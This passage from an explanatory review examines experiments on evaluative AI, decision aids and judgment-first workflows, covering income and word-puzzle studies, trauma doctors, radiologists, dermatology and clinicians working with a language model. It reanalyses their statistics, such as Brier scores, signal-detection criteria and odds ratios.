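One of the five groups, which could get evidence on request, represented evaluative AI. Its members saw no recommendation, but could press one button for evidence that the person earned more than the median and another for evidence against it.

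| Group | People | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| All evidence shown, no recommendation | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and all evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, no recommendation | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

These are ordinary Brier scores, because the question had only two possible answers. The model alone scored 0.178. The group with evidence on request had the worst average score, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154).

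The groups may still have performed differently. The averages for evidence on request and for the recommendation alone differ by 0.057, about three times the standard error that the published figures imply. On its own, a gap that large would usually count as a real difference. Kornowicz's test compared the ranks of the scores instead of their averages, so a few very bad scores had little influence on it, and the p-value includes a correction for testing several hypotheses. Each participant answered only four questions, so being 90% sure and wrong on one adds 0.81/4, or 0.20, to their score.

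The group that got evidence on request also had the most spread-out scores, so it seems likely that some people in it did very badly while most did about as well as everyone else. The experiment doesn't support the idea that evidence on request improves decisions, and gives some reason to suspect that it made them worse.

People who had evidence took longer than people who had no help or only a recommendation, but the groups reported similar mental effort. Miller and Kornowicz had both expected evaluative AI to take more effort.

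Of the 91 people who could see evidence on request, 57 (63%) opened both sets for every question. People usually opened the second set within a few seconds of the first, which suggests they were glancing at both rather than carefully testing a hypothesis.

Participants also described how they had made their decisions. Of those without help, 92% mentioned at least one fact about the people they were judging, compared with 55% of those who could request evidence. Kornowicz suggests that people with a tool relied on it for some of the thinking. They may instead have had something else to write about, since about half of them mentioned the AI.

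The model scored only slightly better than the unaided participants (0.178 against 0.200, where lower is better), so even perfect presentation of its output could not have helped them much unless they added their own knowledge.

### Signal detection and the decision criterion

People can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. Signal detection theory separates two things that affect those mistakes, sensitivity (how well a person can tell true cases from false ones) and the decision criterion (how much evidence the person requires before saying yes).

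Suppose that three people each judge 200 files, of which 100 contain evidence of a crime.

| | Guilty files flagged | Innocent files flagged | Sensitivity | Criterion | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral judge | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1.05 | 0 | 140 |
| Lenient judge | 85 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.04 | −0.52 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 50 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 1.04 | +0.52 | 135 |

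"Lenient" here means requiring little evidence to flag a file. To calculate the two measures, each rate becomes a position on a bell curve, Z, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 70% gives 0.52 and 85% gives 1.04. Rates below 50% give negative values, so 30% gives −0.52. With H for the rate of correct flags and F for the rate of false ones, the formulas are

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

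criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

For the lenient judge, sensitivity is 1.04 − 0 = 1.04 and the criterion is −½ × (1.04 + 0) = −0.52.

The lenient and strict judges are equally accurate and equally good at telling guilty files from innocent ones. But the lenient judge flags 50 innocent files and misses 15 guilty ones, while the strict judge flags 15 innocent files and misses 50 guilty ones. Which judge is better depends on whether a false accusation is worse than a missed crime.

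### Word puzzles

Michaela Benk and Tim Miller used this theory in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Their 290 UK participants decided whether a particular theme was present in each set of 16 words. The sets contained misleading clues. A puzzle might include Mars, Mercury and Saturn, which suggest planets, but Mars could also be a chocolate bar, like Galaxy and Twix. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

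The AI's answers came from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers set their accuracy at 70%. One group had no help. Three groups saw a recommendation, one on its own, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The evaluative group could explore the evidence and the system's uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The evaluative group was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, and the group with only a recommendation was the fastest, at 28.9 seconds. The decision criteria did differ:

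| Group | Criterion compared with the unaided group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 | Yes |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 | Yes |
| Recommendation with exploration | −0.21 | Yes |
| Evidence without recommendation | −0.09 | No |

Participants who saw a recommendation had a lower criterion, meaning they required less evidence before accepting a theme. The criterion also fell between the practice puzzles and the test in the groups that saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, but not in the evaluative and unaided groups. Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" because measuring only accuracy would not reveal it. They give the example of an analyst searching thousands of files for suspects, where a lower criterion means more false accusations.

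There is fairly good evidence that a recommendation shifts people's criterion, but it is less certain that evaluative AI differs from a recommendation in this respect. The criterion is only 0.10 higher with evidence alone than with a bare recommendation, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the difference could easily be chance. The difference between evidence alone and a recommendation with an explanation is much clearer, at 0.25.

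The shift toward accepting more themes is not necessarily harmful. Benk and Miller's statistical model gives a baseline criterion of 1.16, which is very strict. If that describes the unaided participants, those who saw recommendations with explanations were still strict, at about 0.82. Suppose someone with a sensitivity of 1 judges 100 real themes and 100 false ones. At 1.16, they would accept 25 of the real themes and 5 of the false ones, and judge 120 of the 200 correctly. At 0.82, they would accept 37 and 9, and judge 128 correctly. The "bias" would improve this person's decisions unless accepting a false theme is much worse than missing a real one.

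The baseline may also reflect how the statistical model handled age and knowledge, so these figures are only illustrative. But a criterion can be too strict or too lenient, and a tool that leaves it unchanged does not correct either problem.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to a related question, whether a person accepts or rejects an AI's advice. In its model, a tendency to accept advice improves results if the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen results if the person is more accurate. A neutral tendency is best when the two are similarly accurate.

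Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to the shift. Their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the task, not professionals. They were better than the novices at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no different. This doesn't quite show equal susceptibility, which would require comparing how far a recommendation shifts the criterion in each group.

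### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways. The table includes only the destination-prediction task from the vessel-tracking study by Alshehri and colleagues.

| | House prices | Vessels | Incomes | Word puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the system was right | 50% | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| Options | Three | Three | Two | Two |
| Source of evidence | Weight of evidence | Weight of evidence | SHAP | Language model |
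| How people saw it | Menu of prices | All at once | Buttons | Exploration tools |
| Result for evidence without a recommendation | More accurate | Mixed | No better, possibly worse | Equally accurate |

The system's accuracy probably matters most, as it seems to have in the vessel study. If people kept following the house-price model at the same rates, evidence would lose its advantage once the model was right about three-quarters of the time, as Kornowicz's model was.

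Older experiments that Kornowicz summarises fit this explanation. In a 2019 study of detecting deceptive text, Lai and Tan used a system with 87% accuracy. Highlighting the relevant words helped people slightly, and adding a recommendation helped them more. Carton and colleagues (2020) used a system less accurate than people, and neither explanations nor recommendations helped. But Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) found that explanations helped and that a recommendation added nothing, so accuracy can't be the only factor.

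The number of options also matters. With two options, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so someone who has seen why a person might earn more than the median has no other hypothesis to explore. With three price categories, people can compare hypotheses, such as whether "low" or "medium" fits better. Neither the income task nor the word puzzles could test that benefit, which is central to Miller's proposal.

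The effect of using SHAP instead of weight of evidence is harder to judge, because the tools also differed in how much they showed. The house-price tool showed six bars for each price, while the income tool sorted up to 20 facts into two charts with a paragraph below each. Kornowicz's participants had to turn this information into a percentage, whereas the recommendation gave them one to copy.

Kornowicz tested whether having to ask for the evidence matters. People who saw all of it at once scored 0.185, compared with 0.230 for those who had to press buttons to see it. The difference was in the expected direction, but the overall test showed no significant differences between groups. The house-price participants also had to choose from a menu, but they were instructed to look at the evidence for every price, and the evidence for "low" was already on the screen.

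Some experiments found that evidence slows people down and others did not, because they compared it with different things. In the house-price study, people given evidence and people given a recommendation with an explanation took almost equally long. In the income study, people given both a recommendation and evidence took 57 seconds, slightly longer than those who could request evidence. Only people given a recommendation alone were clearly faster. Most of the extra time therefore seems to be spent reading, whether or not the system also gives its answer.

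All of these tasks also avoid the difficulty of combining evidence with a starting probability. Le and colleagues balanced their data so that the three prices were equally common, and by definition about half of all workers earn more than the median. Unlike a doctor considering a rare cancer, participants could therefore ignore the starting probability without much harm.

### Replications

No one seems to have repeated any of these experiments exactly. The vessel-tracking experiment, which had a similar design, comes closest to replicating the house-price study. On its destination task, the evidence again reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. Participants also rated the evidence tool as less predictable than the tools that gave an answer.

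Miller co-authored the house-price, vessel and word-puzzle studies. The fourth study, by Kornowicz, is the only one from outside that group, and its results are the least favourable to evaluative AI. Kornowicz was already developing it when the house-price results came out, so it was not designed as a replication.

Le's group has also extended the comparison to skin cancer diagnosis. In the study described on *Domain 2*, each participant uses both a recommending and an evaluative version of EvaSKan, then rates which is better on a scale from −5 to 5. This addresses one weakness of the house-price study, in which no participant could compare the two. The researchers also ask participants about their experience of diagnosing skin cancer and whether they used any evidence they found in the image themselves.

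## What happens when the users are clinicians or pilots?

Miller intended evaluative AI for people who know their field and have to answer for their decisions. Volunteers who price houses in online studies do neither, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that experts probably use a decision aid differently. Fewer studies have involved experts, and only some of those studies test anything close to Miller's design.

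### Deciding in two minutes

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a decision aid for doctors who treat badly injured children. The leader of the emergency team listens to reports from the ambulance crew and the examining doctor, then decides within minutes whether the child needs treatment such as a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

The researchers first asked 19 doctors at a children's hospital in Washington what the aid should show. Seventeen wanted a recommended treatment, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive it, and 15 wanted the patient information behind it. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed.

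Nine emergency physicians then commented on mock-ups. One mock-up, inspired by Miller's proposal, separated the findings that favoured a treatment from those against it. Several physicians preferred a version that highlighted abnormal findings and changes over time, and the final design followed their preference. The experiment therefore tested a running summary of the patient's condition rather than a display of evidence for and against a treatment. The experiment can show what happens when a system withholds its answer, but it is only a loose test of evaluative AI.

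The participants were 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and critical care specialists from six hospital systems, many of them still in training. Each worked through 12 short cases based on real pediatric patients, deciding both whether the child needed a transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery. A recording described each case for about 90 seconds, and participants then had 30 seconds to finish.

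Each person handled three cases without AI. For another three, a summary filled in on the screen as the recording played. For the remaining six, they also got a recommendation with a risk estimate when the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made nine of each person's 12 recommendations correct. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

The researchers excluded one person who had trouble with the videos and analysed 816 decisions from the other 34. They compared the conditions using odds ratios, which divide the odds of a correct decision in one condition by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

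| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vs no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Summary and recommendation vs no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Summary and recommendation vs summary | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

Only the summary with a recommendation was significantly better than no AI. But the interval for the summary alone ranges from slight harm to nearly double the odds of a correct decision, so the experiment doesn't show that the summary was useless. The experiment was also less likely to detect a benefit from the summary alone, because participants made 204 decisions with it and 408 with a recommendation.

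The next table gives the share of correct answers, according to when the participant settled on the answer.

| | During the recording | After the recording |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Summary | 55% | 65% |
| Summary and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, and doctors without AI did little better. The researchers deliberately picked borderline cases, where an aid has the most room to help. Even with the system's recommendations, doctors scored below the 75% they would have reached by always following them.

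### Did the advice itself help?

The doctors were not significantly more accurate when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong. If they had been taking the advice, wrong advice should have made them less accurate. This casts doubt on the obvious conclusion that experts need an answer as well as information.

In 134 of the 408 decisions (33%), the expert answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. When a recommendation contradicted an answer they had already given, the experts usually kept their answer, whether or not it was right. They switched to the right answer in 15 of the 66 cases where a correct recommendation contradicted them, and to the wrong answer in 2 of the 31 cases where a wrong recommendation contradicted a right answer.

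The 15 corrections amount to less than 4% of the decisions made with a recommendation, so they can't explain the whole improvement. Answers settled during the recording were also correct more often in the cases with a recommendation (64%) than with the summary alone (55%), even though both screens showed the same thing until the recording ended. Part of this gap arises because an early mistake that a doctor later corrects no longer counts among those answers, but this accounts for at most about 3 of the 9 points. The rest may be due to chance, or doctors who expected a recommendation at the end may have thought harder.

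Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the recommendations worked as a form of cognitive forcing by making doctors reconsider. One emergency physician said that disagreement was useful even when the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". There is little support for this claim in the results, since only one participant switched to a right answer after seeing a wrong recommendation.

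### Divided opinions

Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. A senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" to see advice that differed from their own decision, and didn't trust a system without knowing whose judgments it had learned from. A trainee surgeon expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" with a real patient. Others worried that overriding the system could damage their colleagues' trust in them or count against them in court. Such doctors are still fully responsible for the decision but have less freedom to make it, which is Miller's complaint about recommendations.

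Other doctors complained of the opposite problem, getting information without an answer. One physician who commented on the mock-ups said a label such as "medium risk" would only prompt the question "is it recommended, or is it not?"

Participants worried less about the summary, which one trainee called "pretty objective". The researchers see a danger in this, because a summary can mislead by emphasising the wrong finding, and doctors may check it less carefully than a recommendation. Their own display left out information the team had not yet collected. They suggest a future version could show what is missing, how long it would take to get, and how likely it is to change the advice, which a doctor would need to know when deciding whether to wait for a brain scan.

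Emergency care also does not meet one of Miller's conditions, that the person has time to explore the options. In about half of the decisions, participants gave a first answer before hearing the physical examination findings. An aid that depends on comparing hypotheses has little chance to work at that speed.

### Pilots choosing another airport

Airline pilots sometimes have to choose an alternative airport in mid-flight, for example because of bad weather. They may need to compare the weather, fuel required and runway length at several airports while conditions change. Zhang and colleagues used this task to compare a recommendation given at the end with process-oriented support, which supplied relevant information throughout the pilot's reasoning. A process-oriented system can still add a late recommendation to confirm or challenge what the pilot has in mind.

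Mastrianni and colleagues, who borrowed the idea of process-oriented support for the trauma room, report that the pilots disagreed about whether recommendations were useful. They also describe a study in which some intensive care and emergency physicians preferred information they could use to test their own hypotheses over a risk score that might challenge their authority. That study recorded the physicians' preferences but didn't measure whether they made better decisions.

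A radiology program can prepare its advice before the doctor opens the image. A program in a cockpit or a trauma room gets its information at the same time as the person it is helping, or later. Early advice is therefore based on little information, while later advice may come too late to matter, as it did for a third of the decisions about injured children.

### Skin cancer, with and without a named diagnosis

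The skin-cancer study by Le's group comes closer to Miller's design because it uses EvaSKan, in which the user picks the diagnosis to examine. *Understanding the Web Interface of Recommendation-Driven Decision-Aid* explains that the study's recommending version also shows evidence for and against a diagnosis, but only for the one the software recommends. The two versions therefore differ mainly in who chooses the diagnosis. This is a cleaner comparison than the trauma study's, in which the aid with a recommendation gave people everything the other aid did and more.

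Each participant diagnoses eight images with each version. They rate their experience in *Domain 2* on a scale from "no experience" to "expert", so the study doesn't seem to be limited to dermatologists. Its results would need to be separated by experience, because someone who has never diagnosed a melanoma has few hypotheses to test.

In the interview afterwards, the researchers ask how reliable each version seemed, what went wrong, and whether the participant looked at the marked areas of the image or at the weights of evidence. Those answers may be more useful than the scores, since eight images per version are too few to measure one person's accuracy across seven diagnoses. *Domain 2* describes the procedure but reports no results, so it doesn't show whether either version improves a dermatologist's diagnoses.

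A different experiment suggests that experts may not need reasons. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction, without an explanation. This counts against the assumption that giving experts more to read will help them. It doesn't count directly against evaluative AI, because an explanation that defends a prediction is not the same as evidence on several diagnoses.

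In the same experiment, the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did better when an image contained unusual features or irrelevant artefacts such as hair. This supports Miller's view that a person should make the final judgment, at least for images with such artefacts.

### Nine infants and a graph

The Norwegian cerebral palsy project shows how experts use a system over a longer period. Sporsem and colleagues followed the developers for 18 months, while three clinicians tried the software on nine infants. Cerebral palsy is a movement disorder that doctors can usually diagnose with confidence only when a child is between one and two years old. No blood test or other biological marker identifies it early, so specialists watch how a baby moves and rely heavily on intuition.

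The developers had assumed that clinicians would want to know how the software worked, but the standard explanation methods they tried didn't satisfy the clinicians. When asked what they needed, the clinicians couldn't say, so the developers showed them a bare prediction and waited for questions.

The software gave the first infant a risk of 1%, and the clinicians agreed without asking any questions. It also gave the second infant a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

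The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement. One clinician replayed a ten-second clip several times, with little explanation, until the others saw the same sign. The developers copied this method by dividing each three-minute video into five-second windows and plotting the predicted risk for each one, so that clinicians could replay the parts that had raised it.

The third infant's overall risk was 8%, with a rise in the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," one said.

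The eighth infant was the real test, because the software put the risk of cerebral palsy at 76% after the clinicians had judged it to be low. The lead clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" The clinicians watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. They still saw no clear signs of the condition, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

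Sporsem and colleagues conclude that designers should specify "evaluative requirements", their term for what a system must show users and let them do so that they can test its output against their own assessment. The graph suits these users because it leads them back to the raw evidence, which they know how to read, whereas a parent would learn much less from replaying the same clip.

The graph shows where the predicted risk rises but not why. The clenched fist was the clinicians' own explanation, and the model may have responded to something else. The researchers warn that this can create an illusion of understanding, where clinicians believe that the software reasons as they do. They may then give its prediction too much weight when it matches their judgment, and assume that they have missed something when it doesn't. The eighth infant's case fits the second worry, although the extra checks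 may also have been medically sensible.

The case study isn't enough to tell which it was. The researchers don't report which infants turned out to have cerebral palsy, and since nine out of ten infants in the screening programme don't have it, agreement on low risk was to be expected. Two authors also took part as informants, and one of them may benefit financially if the system goes on sale. Replaying videos also takes longer than accepting or rejecting a number, so a hospital that buys such a system to save time could be disappointed.

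### Tool, checker, second opinion or guide

In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, 2025), 30 clinicians described how they would use AI to detect melanoma. They were 17 dermatologists, six family doctors with an interest in skin cancer, and seven melanographers, who photograph the skin and screen it for suspicious lesions. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had used an AI tool for skin imaging in research or practice.

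Some clinicians saw AI as one source of information among many, to weigh along with the patient's history and the feel of the lesion. Experienced ones often found that it added little. One dermatologist's team turned off software that detects changes in moles because "it circles so many things".

Many clinicians preferred to use AI to check decisions they had already made. One melanographer said, "I quite like it when AI agrees with me." For one dermatologist, only confidence changed. Greater confidence is welcome if the clinician was right, but consulting AI for reassurance could also make clinicians surer of their mistakes.

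Experienced clinicians had a smaller use for the AI, as a second opinion on the few lesions that still puzzled them. Some would remove a doubtful lesion even if the AI classified it as harmless. That can be sensible, because missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole. Others hoped a second opinion would spare patients unnecessary surgery.

The clinicians worried most about people consulting AI as an expert guide before thinking for themselves. Beginners have the most to gain from such a guide, but they are the least able to notice its errors and may never develop their own judgment. One melanographer admitted relying on the AI most when new to the job. A dermatologist had once expected the tools to help beginners most, but had come to believe that using them safely takes experience.

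Miller's proposal might solve this problem, since a beginner who examines the evidence on several diagnoses gets some practice in weighing it. The interviews can't show whether it would work, because they record clinicians' views on the predictions and warnings that existing products give. Clinicians who have never used a tool that presents evidence against their diagnosis are unlikely to ask for one.

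### An answer to check against

Experts in these studies often want both the evidence and an answer to compare with their own. Most of the surveyed trauma doctors asked for both, the Norwegian clinicians were given both, and many of the melanoma clinicians used the AI's answer as a check. This preference counts against the strictest form of evaluative AI, in which the system never gives its answer. It fits Miller's alternative, in which the system intervenes only when it strongly disagrees with the user, though the trauma doctors rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them.

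Experts may want support that doesn't improve their decisions. Of the studies described here, only the trauma study reports directly measuring experts' accuracy with and without a recommendation. It simulated errors in the recommendations but not in the summaries, so it couldn't show whether experts would spot bad evidence. This matters for evaluative AI because such a system offers only evidence.

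The trauma study was also too small to distinguish the effects of its two forms of help. The difference between them was 1.78 times its standard error, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. If the true odds ratio is the measured 1.44, a study of the same design would need 34 × (2.8/1.78)², or about 85 clinicians. Detecting the smaller advantage of the summary over no AI would take about 280. Recruiting that many surgeons and emergency physicians would be far harder than finding volunteers online.

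## Should people commit to their own answer before the system speaks?

An evaluative system shows evidence on a hypothesis the user picks, so people have to start thinking before they see its output. Some researchers recommend going further and using a judgment-first workflow, where users record their own answer before seeing the system's. But people may then stick to their own answer, as the trauma doctors usually did even when the system was right.

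Picking a hypothesis commits people less than recording an answer does. A doctor who clicks on "basal cell carcinoma" to see the evidence may consider it only one possibility. Nearly all the experiments on order had people record an answer, so they are an imperfect guide to evaluative AI.

### Making people stop and think

Asking people for their own answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where it includes checklists, compulsory pauses, and requiring doctors to explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis. Cognitive forcing draws on dual-process theory, according to which people make most decisions by fast, intuitive thinking and rarely switch to slow, analytical thinking because it takes more effort.

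Results in medicine are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after training to counter common biases. In another study, training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors.

A decision aid can give advice on request, delay it, or ask for a first answer that the user can update. It can also show an explanation without the answer, so the user has to work out what the explanation implies. Evaluative AI combines advice on request with explanations that omit the answer, and covers every option instead of one.

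Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these versions (request, delay and update) on 199 people, using the meal task described earlier. In a quarter of the meals, their simulated AI failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
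| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with a simple explanation and 48% of the time with forcing. Forcing helped, but people without any AI still did much better on those meals.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The figures imply that in those cases people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with a simple explanation and 67% with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also interprets the experiment as showing less reliance on correct predictions. Forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

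The well-known finding that people dislike the designs that help them most is weaker than it sounds. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with simple explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant, though they did find the forcing designs more complex. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. The more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong.

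Forcing also seems to work better on people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in this trait.

Withholding part of an explanation may not help either. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 others corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

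### Does it help people learn?

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured learning with questions about which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on knowing one fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. Each fact came up three times, first to test what people knew, then with help, and then to test what they had learned.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that people achieved. For example, someone who goes from 50% to 70% gains 20 of a possible 50 points and scores 0.4. The comparison column shows how much people learned when told only whether their answer was right.

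| Help | People | Gain with help | Gain afterwards | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| First answer, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly more learning than the comparison. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the experiment with new participants and got the same result. They suggest that people who have a recommendation can act on it without thinking through the reasons. People who answered first may have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without combining it with what they knew.

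This supports Miller's case for withholding the answer, but the study tested it under favorable conditions. The simulated AI was always right, and someone who reads that avocados are high in fat while looking at a plate with avocado on it is only one step from the answer. The final questions also came within minutes, so they don't show that the learning lasted.

A newer experiment that tested people days later found no such benefit. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 US adults practised checking health claims, with some seeing the AI's answer first and others seeing the evidence first. After a median of eight days, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without an AI answer. The evidence-first group's odds of a correct judgment were 0.79 times those of the answer-first group (95% confidence interval 0.62 to just over 1), so it did no better and possibly worse. The groups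 also differed in the feedback they got and in whether they committed to an answer, so the order alone may not explain the result.

### Radiologists and the red triangle

Professionals may be harder to influence than volunteers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the X-rays, while the other eight recorded their own findings before seeing it and could then revise them. A red triangle marked each finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely.

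Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with 71% of its flags, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. The difference (p = 0.07) was significant at the study's threshold of 0.1, but not at the usual 0.05.

Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% line gives better evidence that the triangle itself mattered. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. For radiologists who answered first, the jump was 15 points. They hardly revised anything, so their jump must mostly reflect real differences between the two sets of findings. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is a rough measure of the triangle's influence.

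That influence came mostly from findings that were not urgent. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, the two groups accepted it at nearly the same rate, 67% and 65%.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output first were 91% accurate, and those who answered first were 90% accurate. The AI alone was 94% accurate. Seeing its output first helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not take longer.

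The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Most of their answers already matched the AI's, but they revised only about 5% of those that didn't. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. That last result is worrying, because disagreeing with a fairly accurate system is a good reason to ask someone else.

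### Skin diagnosis by lay people and physicians

The 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, in which clinicians did best with a prediction alone, also tested whether it matters if people answer before or after the AI does. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the experiments. In one, 623 lay people judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or ordinary moles, with an AI that classified ten of them correctly. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named possible diagnoses for 12 images of various skin diseases, with an AI that was correct about 79% of the time.

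In half the conditions, people answered alone and then again with the AI's output. In the others, they answered with the AI's output and then reconsidered with it hidden, so everyone made two decisions per image.

Final accuracy did not differ by order in either experiment. For lay people, the 95% confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than about 3 points. For physicians, the interval was much wider, from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other.

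People seemed to defer more when the AI came first. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. Among lay people, the deferential share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average with the AI first, though this increase was not significant after adjusting for other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, for those who saw explanations written by a language model.

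This measure exaggerates deference because it can count physicians' own mistakes as deference to the AI. Unaided, physicians got only 11.5% of their first-choice diagnoses right. A physician with that success rate who ignored the AI completely would miss two cases in a row 78% of the time, and might then be labeled deferential because the AI was also wrong about those two. Since people have to get answers wrong to be labeled deferential, it is also unsurprising that those with the label had been less accurate before they saw the AI.

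The comparison between orders is fairer because the same flaw affects both. But the study had eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 physicians in each, so a 19-point rise represents only about four people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, says that physicians' ability to catch the AI's errors "depends on thinking for themselves first". That is a reasonable suspicion, but the results don't establish it.

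### Clinicians and a language model

*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The clinicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and the next steps. They worked with a version of GPT-4, since superseded, which the researchers had instructed to analyse the case and then compare its analysis with the clinician's. The comparison showed who had proposed each diagnosis and what supported or contradicted it.

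Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second group had scored 75% on their first answers, using only ordinary resources such as search engines, so their gain includes any benefit from a second look. The AI alone averaged 87%.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that matters most to a patient (confidence interval 1 to 16 points). The researchers assigned the order by session, with up to five people in each, rather than by individual, so the 70 clinicians provide fewer than 70 independent observations.

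The software may explain part of the disadvantage of answering first. Clinicians who did so pasted in their answers together with the case, although the researchers had told the model to disregard those answers in its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the clinician-first cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first ones. A clinician could easily mistake this repetition for independent agreement. A system can avoid the problem by completing its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer.

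Answering first did not stop these clinicians from changing their minds. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The radiologists had seen a triangle and a percentage, whereas these clinicians read comments on their own diagnoses and had to say whether they were keeping or changing their answers. The clinicians were also volunteers who mostly liked AI already. Still, the contrast suggests that what people see after their first answer matters more than whether they give one.

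### When the first answer becomes the anchor

A person's first answer is valuable because it is independent of the system's. Suppose a pathologist and a program each estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has a typical error of 7.1 points. If the pathologist sees the program's figure first and shifts towards it, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of 8.7 points.

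But independence helps only if the pathologist then uses the program's estimate. If w is the fraction of the distance that the pathologist moves towards it, the formula is

typical error = 10 × √((1 − w)² + w²)

A pathologist who commits to an estimate first and then moves 10% of the way toward the program's figure has a typical error of 9.1 points, which is worse than that of the colleague who saw the program's figure first and averaged. To do better than the colleague, the pathologist has to move at least 15% of the way.

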